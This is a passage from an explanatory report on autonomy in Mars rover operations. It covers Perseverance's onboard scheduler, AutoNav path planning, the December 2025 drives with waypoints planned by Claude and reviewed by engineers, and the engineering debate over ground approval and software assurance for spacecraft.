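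Six failures in roughly 260 plans is about one in 43. Waldram does not give a comparable figure for the old method, so it is unclear whether failures became rarer overall. The detailed count also ends in early 2025, less than a year after SP2 was complete. Chien said later that year that the team had seen very few anomalies in flight, but gave no number.

When something does go wrong, operators can find it harder to understand than an ordinary command error. OBP adjusts heating to work around limits in the rover's hardware and existing software, but the ground tools do not show these adjustments. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover can therefore seem to disobey the laws of physics, and that operators tolerate the resulting "sense of helplessness" only because of the benefit.

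The mission built a tool that uses the data from Mars to produce a second copy of the plan with the actual times, and a dashboard that shows how the schedule changed during the day and why.

### Simulation, cutoffs and fault protection

Before each uplink, operators run the plan file through a simulator that uses modules from the rover's flight software. The simulator starts from the latest data from Mars, checks the file, makes a schedule, and simulates the day, including any rescheduling. If an activity does not fit, another tool shows why, so operators can correct the plan before the rover has to drop the activity.

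Connell and colleagues list several differences between the simulation and the real rover. Activities take different amounts of time, so OBP reschedules at different moments. The simulation also uses predictions for the battery charge and all the temperatures. The temperatures matter most, because thermal data caused more activity failures than anything else. If a prediction is wrong, a plan can look fine in simulation and still fail on Mars.

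Cutoffs limit the disruption when an activity runs too long. Operators do not have to work out each cutoff by hand, because the ground tools have an option to protect time for the most important activities. The rover now runs a cleanup sequence only when it cuts an activity off, rather than after every activity, as it did under the old method.

OBP cannot override fault protection. In the failed sampling attempts of October 2023, fault protection stopped the work, and all OBP could do afterward was save energy.

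### Going back to the old method

The mission also wrote down when it would return to master/sub-master operations. Most of the criteria that Hazelrig and colleagues list concern the workload of the staff:

- On the first day, a planning shift of ten hours was acceptable if the problems looked like one-off difficulties of the transition.
- If several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, the team would reassess.
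- The team would decide by Thursday whether to use OBP for Friday's three-sol plan.
- The team might switch back if a fault in the simulator left a gap in the checking of commands, or if staff needed too many workarounds.
- If the rover's heating behaved even slightly oddly, the team would probably switch back.

The last criterion was by far the strictest, although the team set no temperature limit and relied on judgment. The thermal data contained anomalies, but none led the team to abandon OBP.

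By January 2025, according to Waldram, the mission had gone back to the old method only for a flight software update and for solar conjunction, when the sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. Chien reported in September 2025 that no anomaly had forced the team to go back to it. Neither explains why the team used the old method for conjunction, but a fixed sequence may have seemed safer when operators could not step in.

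The team did not want to maintain two full ways of operating, partly because doing so risked commanding errors. Waldram adds that training staff in both methods, and in how to switch between them, would have been confusing, and that planning would have taken longer.

Operators still need the old method when the rover is in safe mode and during software updates. Hazelrig and colleagues limited the extra work by designing the two methods to share as much as possible. Operators write constraints in the same planning tool for both, and only a few designs apply to the old method alone.

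The old method is also useful as a fallback only if operators remember how to use it. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotics team between September 2024 and December 2025, equivalent to 53% of its size, and that the mission could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Operators who joined after October 2023 have had few chances to plan an ordinary sol without OBP.

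## Mars rover drives: routes chosen onboard and the AI-planned drives of December 2025

Perseverance's onboard planner (OBP) decides when a drive starts and, within limits, how long it lasts, but it doesn't choose the route. Engineers called rover planners lay out the route as a series of waypoints. Between waypoints, a program called AutoNav usually picks the path, which nobody on Earth sees until the rover has driven it. In December 2025, JPL used an AI model on the ground to choose the waypoints for two drives, and engineers checked its work before the rover moved.

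### How AutoNav picks a path

As the rover drives, it takes a pair of images about once per meter, and AutoNav uses them to build a height map of the ground ahead. ENav, AutoNav's path-planning software, then looks for a route. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), which predates the landing, describes a version that considered 1,694 candidate paths, each about 6 meters long:

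1. ENav builds the candidates from turns and arcs, because the rover cannot steer while it is moving.
2. It gives each path a cost and sorts the paths from cheapest to most expensive.
3. Starting with the cheapest, it checks at regular intervals along each path whether the rover could stand there safely.
4. Once it has found a safe path, it keeps checking others until it reaches a set number of checks, then takes the cheapest safe path it has found.

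*MLNav* (2022) points out that ENav can miss a better path further down the list because it stops after a set number of checks. OBP's scheduler makes a similar compromise.

The safety check finds the highest and lowest ground each wheel might touch. It then uses these heights to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and belly clearance, and rejects the path if any is outside its limit. To allow for slipping, ENav enlarges the area where each wheel might be, according to a paper quoted in IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*.

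This check lets the rover straddle a rock that fits underneath it, which an older method would have avoided. But because the check assumes the worst, it also rules out some safe paths. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) compared the check with an ideal planner in simulation. When rocks covered 15% of the ground, path inefficiency, a measure of detours, was 12% with the check and almost zero with the ideal planner. At 20% coverage, the figures were 33% and 3%.

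### Zones, limits and hazards the software cannot see

AutoNav assesses only the shape of the ground. Rover planners therefore have to mark other hazards by hand, as Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*. The planners draw "keep-out" zones, which the path must not enter, around possible sand traps and things the rover should not drive over, such as scientific targets and sample tubes. They can also draw "keep-in" zones, which the path must not leave. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) says ENav considers these zones together with the terrain when it compares routes.

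Rover planners also set limits for each drive, including a cutoff time and the maximum tilt and slip. Slip is the difference between how far the wheels have rolled and how far the cameras show the rover has moved. The rover can't measure slip until it has started slipping, so the limit can only stop a drive that is already going badly.

Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, describe such a case. On sol 548 the rover tried to cross a sand ripple that it had crossed without trouble four months earlier. It measured 65.5% slip, above the limit of 60%, and stopped after 20 meters of a planned 200-meter drive. The rover planners raised the limit to 90% for the next attempt, but the rover stopped again because it exceeded a second limit, on average slip. They raised that limit too, and the third attempt succeeded.

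Researchers are trying to teach the software to recognize slippery ground in advance. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a model on images and slip measurements from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving. They added its predictions to ENav's map of hazards and left the path search unchanged. They tested the system on a similar rover on Earth, where the model ran on a separate graphics processor because the rover's computer was not powerful enough.

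### What the 88% counts

Earlier NASA rovers used autonomous navigation for less than 7% of their driving, mostly to add some distance at the end of a route that people had planned. One reason was that they drove 4 to 10 times more slowly with it on, because they paused for about two minutes at each step to process images. Perseverance has a second computer for images and can usually plan without stopping.

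*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record was 2.4 km, which the rover Opportunity accumulated over 14 years.

"Evaluated" is a broader term than it sounds. It includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path from Earth. The mission's breakdowns by driving mode separate the two:

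| | Sol 562 (2022) | Sol 1265 (September 2024) | Sol 1710 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 13.2 km | About 30 km | 42.3 km |
| Rover chose its own path | 75.6% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Rover assessed the terrain but did not choose the path | 12.4% | 15.9% | Not given |
| Total described as autonomous | 88% | 91% | Over 90% |

The rover has therefore chosen its own route for about three-quarters of the distance since 2022, and the rise from 88% to over 90% came from drives on which it only assessed the terrain. Three-quarters is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 7% on earlier rovers. NASA (2026) announced that on October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. It had driven most of that distance by December 2025, so the share is unlikely to have changed much since.

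### How AutoNav earned longer drives

Before the team released AutoNav for routine use, engineers ran the mapping software alone in an area of sand ripples to see how well it captured them. The first long stretch of routine use was a return trip over familiar ground, which covered about 2 km in 15 drives.

In a campaign to reach an ancient river delta in March and April 2022, Perseverance drove just over 5 km in 31 sols, and AutoNav planned 94.8% of the distance. At the end of the campaign, the rover drove 699.9 meters over three sols without anyone on Earth confirming its position at the start of each new sol. The team had chosen a longer route around the ripples because it did not yet know how AutoNav would perform in dense sand.

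Rover planners drew a straight 520-meter route through a later boulder field. The rover drove 759 meters, partly because it had to avoid hazards that satellite images did not show, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*.

AutoNav's conservative limits could also prevent it from finding a route. At landing, its tilt limit was 16 degrees, which engineers had based on the worst performance of Curiosity's test rover in pure sand. In spring 2024, steep and rocky ground left AutoNav unable to find an acceptable path for two months. People planned the drives instead, and these averaged 43 meters, compared with about 130 for AutoNav drives. The failure delayed the rover but did not put it in danger.

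The team then changed the software and relaxed some limits, after simulations showed that relaxing them would not harm overall performance. The rover received the new version in August 2025. The team had not finished testing it, because engineers had removed some of the twin rover's wheel motors for durability tests. Maimone and colleagues report that the mission kept the new driving features switched off until the software testing was complete.

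Keep-out zones are useful only if the rover can locate itself on the map, and its position estimate becomes less certain as it drives. In February 2026, Perseverance began matching its images against an orbital map stored on board to find its position. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree.

### AEGIS, a choice of rocks

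Software also chooses some of the rover's scientific targets. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) examines a picture of the surroundings, usually after a drive, and picks a rock for the rover's laser instrument to measure, so a poor choice wastes one measurement. Scientists specify in advance what kind of target they want, and operators decide when AEGIS may run.

The best-documented use of the AEGIS targeting software is on Curiosity, which has used it routinely since 2016. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that it picked the type of material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it.

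### Two drives with waypoints from Claude

AutoNav looks only a short distance ahead, so people still have to choose the general route. For the drives of December 8 and 10, 2025, JPL gave this job to Claude, an Anthropic AI model that can interpret images as well as text.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the model analyzed high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers also gave Claude knowledge from their years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-meter segments into a path, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the language rover planners use.

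JPL says Claude used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude did not have the pictures taken from the ground. Anthropic is probably right, because JPL's detailed description mentions only orbital pictures and slope data. Even the best orbital pictures have a resolution of about 25 cm, so they can miss hazards that the rover's cameras would show.

Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulation of the rover that Anthropic says the team uses every day, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover's drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. They adjusted it in a narrow corridor after ground-level pictures gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. JPL's summary says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which can be true only of the first draft.

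JPL does not name whoever approved the uplink. It says the engineering team completed the checks before sending the commands, so these drives had the same kind of approval on the ground as an ordinary human-planned route.

Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second, both well above its usual distance with AutoNav. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths as it went, so AutoNav was still working between Claude's waypoints. On NASA's map of that drive, which has seven waypoints, the actual route closely follows the planned one.

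### Why the newer planner got more review

On these drives, people checked Claude's waypoints but not the path AutoNav chose between them. AutoNav had a track record of more than 30 km, while Claude had none on Mars. AutoNav also makes much smaller decisions and tests every path it takes against fixed limits. No comparable check could show that Claude's whole route was sound.

There were also practical reasons to review Claude's plans but not AutoNav's choices. Nobody can review AutoNav's choices in time without stopping the rover every few meters. Claude worked on the ground before the uplink, so reviewing its plans took only staff time.

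The correction near the sand ripples suggests that this review was useful. AutoNav can steer around a boulder that a route planner has missed, but it cannot reliably recognize loose sand. If a waypoint leads the rover into sand, the main onboard protection is the slip limit, which acts only after the wheels have begun to slip. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Claude's original route might well have been safe, but the onboard software was poorly suited to catching a route that led into sand.

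### What two drives can show

The December drives showed that an AI model could turn orbital data into valid rover commands, and that engineers could fit its work into their normal process. People needed to change little on these two routes.

Two drives give almost no information about how often such routes would fail. A planner whose routes caused trouble on a quarter of drives would still complete two in a row more than half the time (0.75² ≈ 0.56). Human-planned routes also fail sometimes. In the first 562 sols, 15 of 169 planned drives, or about 9%, ended in an unexpected fault. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that Claude's routes did better than that would take about 32 drives in a row without a fault (0.91³² ≈ 0.05), on terrain of similar difficulty.

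Even then, the result would reflect human corrections and AutoNav's steering as well as Claude's planning. Engineers could judge Claude alone without sending any routes to Mars. They could have it plan many past drives, using only the data available at the time, and count the changes that experienced drivers would insist on.

Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but neither account gives measured times. The saving depends on how much checking drivers still do, because comparing every waypoint with ground-level pictures repeats part of the work that Claude was supposed to take over.

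It is unclear whether the team has used the method again. In August 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) mentioned only the 2025 test, and *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described AI route preparation as a tool NASA was still testing.

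## Why many missions still approve each plan on the ground

Operators still usually approve each plan on the ground. Chien noted in 2022 that only a small fraction of space missions carried significant autonomy software. Some of the software he cited, such as AEGIS, picks targets but doesn't plan the rover's day.

Much of the published evidence on managers' objections comes from engineers who hoped to overcome them. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, c. 2005) reports that managers usually saw autonomy software as an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it. It calls Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) only partial exceptions, because Deep Space 1 cut its experiment to a short, non-critical period and EO-1 waited until it had finished its main mission.

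### The case for approval

Chien and colleagues point out that a typical space mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that, if one is lost, it usually takes years to launch another like it. Freed and colleagues explain why relying on complex automation is riskier for an uncrewed spacecraft than for an aircraft. Manufacturers test an aircraft's automation on many flights before it enters service. Design flaws still emerge later, but they rarely cause a disaster, because a pilot can take over and cutting a flight short does little harm. An uncrewed spacecraft has no pilot to take over, and its software gets few flight tests before a mission depends on it.

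Ground tests cannot fully make up for this. Stephen Kuhn, a systems engineer on Perseverance's planner, described the change as a move "from determinism to emergence" in the title of a 2019 paper that Parjan and Gaines cite. The onboard planner (OBP) works out the timeline during the day, making about 28 schedules per plan. If each schedule could turn out in just two ways, the plan could unfold in 2^28, or about 268 million, ways. Many would be nearly identical, but testers can't know in advance which differences matter. EO-1's testers faced the same problem with their 275 billion combinations.

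People may also catch errors in the planner's model. Most spacecraft components are one of a kind, so engineers have little historical data for modeling them. An experienced operator may know about a quirk that nobody has written down. Even written knowledge may not be in a form that software can use. When Perseverance landed, its ground software could check only about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules, according to Hazelrig and colleagues, and people had to check most of the others. OBP did not need all these rules because people still write its command sequences, but a planner with more freedom would need more of them.

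Validation takes money and staff that a mission could use elsewhere. Perseverance's engineers designed its ground system around the future planner, so they dropped some improvements to practices inherited from Curiosity and postponed others, usually for years. They had also discarded most of Curiosity's tools. Four months before landing, they still needed more than two hours to package a set of commands for uplink, and they had to repeat the packaging after each revision.

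Some missions would gain little from planning onboard. Freed and colleagues concede that timed sequences work well while a probe is cruising through deep space, because celestial mechanics accounts for most of what changes. An onboard planner is most useful when predictions are poor, and predictions are usually good during a quiet cruise.

### What approval costs and what it cannot prevent

Approving a fixed plan also leaves time and energy unused. On Curiosity, that time and energy would have allowed roughly three more hours of work per sol. Such losses are easy to overlook because no activity fails.

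Suppose an onboard planner increases a mission's scientific output by 10%, about the gain reported for Perseverance, but has a probability p of causing the loss of the spacecraft at the start. Expected output is then 1.1 × (1 − p) times the output without the planner, so the mission breaks even at p ≈ 9%. A manager could reasonably insist on a far lower risk, because a loss also wastes years of work and may end a line of research. But if the added risk were one in a thousand, the gain would easily outweigh it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether engineers can show that the risk is that small.

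The plan that reviewers approve also relies on predictions, which may be wrong by the time the spacecraft acts. Freed and colleagues give the example of a sequence that turns a thruster on at a set time and off 2.3 seconds later. If the spacecraft has drifted, the sequence still fires the thruster for 2.3 seconds and leaves the spacecraft pointing the wrong way. Software told to keep a camera on its target would measure the spacecraft's actual orientation and correct it if necessary. When conditions differ too much from the prediction, a spacecraft on a fixed sequence may have to stop and wait in safe mode for new commands.

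Operators can also reduce the number of cases that matter. Hazelrig and colleagues point out that Perseverance uses most of its cameras in daylight, and that its heating is much simpler to handle if operators promise never to make it drive blind at midnight. Such restrictions rule out whole groups of schedules, but only if operators follow them. Several of EO-1's faults began when operators did something the testers had not simulated.

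Independent checks can limit the harm when the planner is wrong, as EO-1's layers of protection did. Freed and colleagues describe a case on Earth that shows both the value of such checks and how hard it is to know which ones are needed. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, control software called 3T ran an experimental water-recycling system with about 200 sensors and actuators. It ran unattended for nearly 99% of a 6,768-hour test. The engineers kept someone there overnight for the first three months, then decided this was unnecessary.

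Every six weeks or so, faulty data from the center's network cut the software's executive off from the programs that controlled the hardware, and the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. Once, a pump drew air into filter membranes at high pressure and ruined them. The team then added timers that put each part of the system into a safe state if it received nothing from the executive for about five minutes. These timers protected the system for the rest of the test.

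The timers were far simpler than the software they guarded against, so engineers could trust them more easily. But the team added them only after the failures had damaged equipment, which staff on the ground could repair. A spacecraft team has to think of most such safeguards before launch.

Approving every plan on the ground may not be practical for some future missions. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for more adaptable spacecraft, considers missions to places such as oceans beneath the ice of other worlds, where people would have little or no chance to intervene. It argues that today's autonomy, which relies on models that engineers prepare in advance, would not be good enough there. The case for ground approval is weaker on such missions, but so is the case for current planners, because people are least able to give a planner an accurate model in the same places where they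 are least able to review its plans.

### The debate over assurance

Engineers on both sides agree that they cannot test everything. They disagree about what should fill the gap.

In his 2022 paper on formal methods, Chien argues that testing and manual review will not keep up as software becomes more complex, because the number of test cases becomes unmanageable and reviewing designs and code by hand takes too much expert labor. Formal methods, which analyze software mathematically, may therefore be the best hope for reliable autonomy. Yet in every project he surveyed, engineers relied mainly on testing and review. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods they used were programs that scan code for errors.

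One reason is that proving a planner makes only valid plans takes a lot of work. Engineers might have to formally describe the planner's model of the spacecraft, its planning algorithm and what counts as a valid plan. They would write the last two descriptions mainly for the proof. They would also have to check them, because if either is wrong, even a sound proof can be useless for judging the spacecraft.

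A proof may also require searching every possible course of events, which is often too much for any computer. Engineers can instead search for violations and stop when they run out of time. This can cover far more cases than ordinary testing, but like testing, it cannot show that no errors remain.

Freed and colleagues were more hopeful. They cited a controlled experiment that compared ordinary testing with three kinds of analysis tool on the executive of K9, a NASA research rover. Each tool did better than testing in its own way, especially at finding timing errors like the one that stopped the Remote Agent in 1999. They also expected engineers to validate a general-purpose planning program once and then reuse it, so that each new mission would only have to check its own model, which specialists can read and criticize more easily than code. But Freed and colleagues acknowledged that no mission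 had yet demonstrated the whole approach.

EO-1's experience supports only part of this. Its team reused more than 80% of the flight software written for the cancelled TechSat-21 mission and reached its first test flight about 18 months after switching missions, but had to redo all the modeling. Chien adds that most of EO-1's anomalies came from systems engineering (how the parts fitted together) rather than basic programming errors. A proof about the planning program alone would have prevented few of them.

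Martin Feather, who had helped test the Remote Agent's planner, later led research at JPL on ways to make assurance cheaper. JPL (2023) describes the aim as replacing some expensive manual testing with analyses and tests that software could generate from a model of the system's design. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, tried another method when engineers added a planner to a CubeSat already in orbit. They wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Reviewers can use it to see which claims lack support, but it does not prove the software correct. The researchers chose a small satellite partly to keep the argument manageable, so their trial provides little evidence of how well the method would work for a Mars rover.

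More recent work has not settled the question. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a review done at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Lin and Logsdon (2026) warn that evidence about an AI model does not automatically apply to the whole system that uses it. They favor several layers of assurance, including checks while the software is running. Their warning mainly concerns software that learns its behavior from data. OBP and EO-1's planner, CASPER, follow rules that people wrote, so engineers can at least inspect those rules. The case for keeping a human reviewer is stronger for learned software.

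Checking during operation that each plan is safe is easier than proving that a planner will never make an unsafe one, which is one of the hardest problems. However, these checks do not ensure that a plan is worth carrying out. Operators who worry mainly about losing the spacecraft could accept a planner based on these checks, but those who must also avoid wasting days would need more evidence about the planner itself.

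### Curiosity's 2025 update

A mission can loosen a fixed timeline by letting the spacecraft make small decisions, without giving it a full onboard planner. JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025) describes how Curiosity's team now lets the rover go to sleep if it finishes its activities early, instead of waiting for the scheduled end of the day's work.

The team needed to save energy because the plutonium in the rover's generator is decaying, so the batteries take longer to recharge and less energy is left for science each day. Going to sleep early may save the rover only 10 or 20 minutes of activity, but these savings add up.

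The update also lets Curiosity do two or three things at once, such as sending data to an orbiter while it drives, moves its arm or takes pictures. Engineers began studying such combinations in 2021 and have since tried all of these on Mars. Combining tasks shortens the day's plan but gives the rover little new authority, because engineers decide beforehand which tasks are safe to combine.

Engineers still send Curiosity a list of tasks, which it generally completes one by one, and they still pad their estimates of how long the tasks will take. JPL does not describe any ability to reorder the list or add an activity in the time saved, so although Curiosity recovers some of the energy that this padding would waste, people decide how to use it in a later plan. Perseverance, by contrast, can use saved energy for an optional activity the same day.

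Reidar Larsen, who led the work, said the team had been "more like cautious parents earlier in the mission". He attributed the change to growing trust in the rover. JPL adds that some of the rover's quirks had appeared only after years on Mars. There is also much less to test in the early nap than in a scheduler, because the nap doesn't change the order or content of the activities.

Freed and colleagues had recommended this kind of gradual change two decades earlier, so that managers would not have to make "large leaps of faith". They suggested letting software adjust the timing of actions first, then their order, then the method used to reach a goal, and finally the choice of goals. Perseverance's rollout took the first two steps in that order and skipped the third, but let the rover decide whether to run optional activities.

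### Why few missions followed EO-1

EO-1's planner entered daily use in 2004 or 2005, but no Mars rover had one in regular use until 2023. Hazelrig and colleagues record two earlier occasions when Mars missions considered the idea:

- In 2007, engineers proposed adding both CASPER and the AEGIS targeting software to the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The mission approved AEGIS, which entered use in 2010, but not CASPER.
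- Curiosity's designers evaluated an onboard scheduler early in the project and did not include it.

Hazelrig and colleagues do not explain either decision. A likely reason for the first is that AEGIS could do less damage than a scheduler, since a poor schedule can waste a day or run down the battery. The rovers' limited computing power may also have counted against CASPER.

The evidence is better for a general reluctance to go first. Freed and colleagues write that people understandably do not want complex software to have its first critical use on their own mission. Freed and colleagues consider a long record of use perhaps the best source of trust, but software can't build a record in space if every manager waits for someone else to fly it. EO-1 avoided this problem because it had already completed its main mission, but Chien and colleagues expected future missions to be more cautious.

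In *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), Amini and colleagues argued that institutional barriers, more than technical ones, had kept autonomy out of planetary missions even though flight demonstrations had succeeded. They called for new ways to bring autonomy into missions and for a study of how much it could save in operating costs. As advocates of autonomy, they had reason to play down the technical objections. Freed and colleagues had already called for a broad study of the barriers, involving managers and engineers as well as developers, and admitted that nobody had carried one out.

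Without such a study, other explanations remain conjecture. EO-1's savings may have persuaded few managers because much of them came from automating work on the ground. A shortage of experienced people may also matter. By March 2025, Perseverance no longer had a team developing or testing OBP's flight software, although several engineers who had done that work were still on the mission. Another project that wanted a similar planner would need their help or have to train its own specialists.
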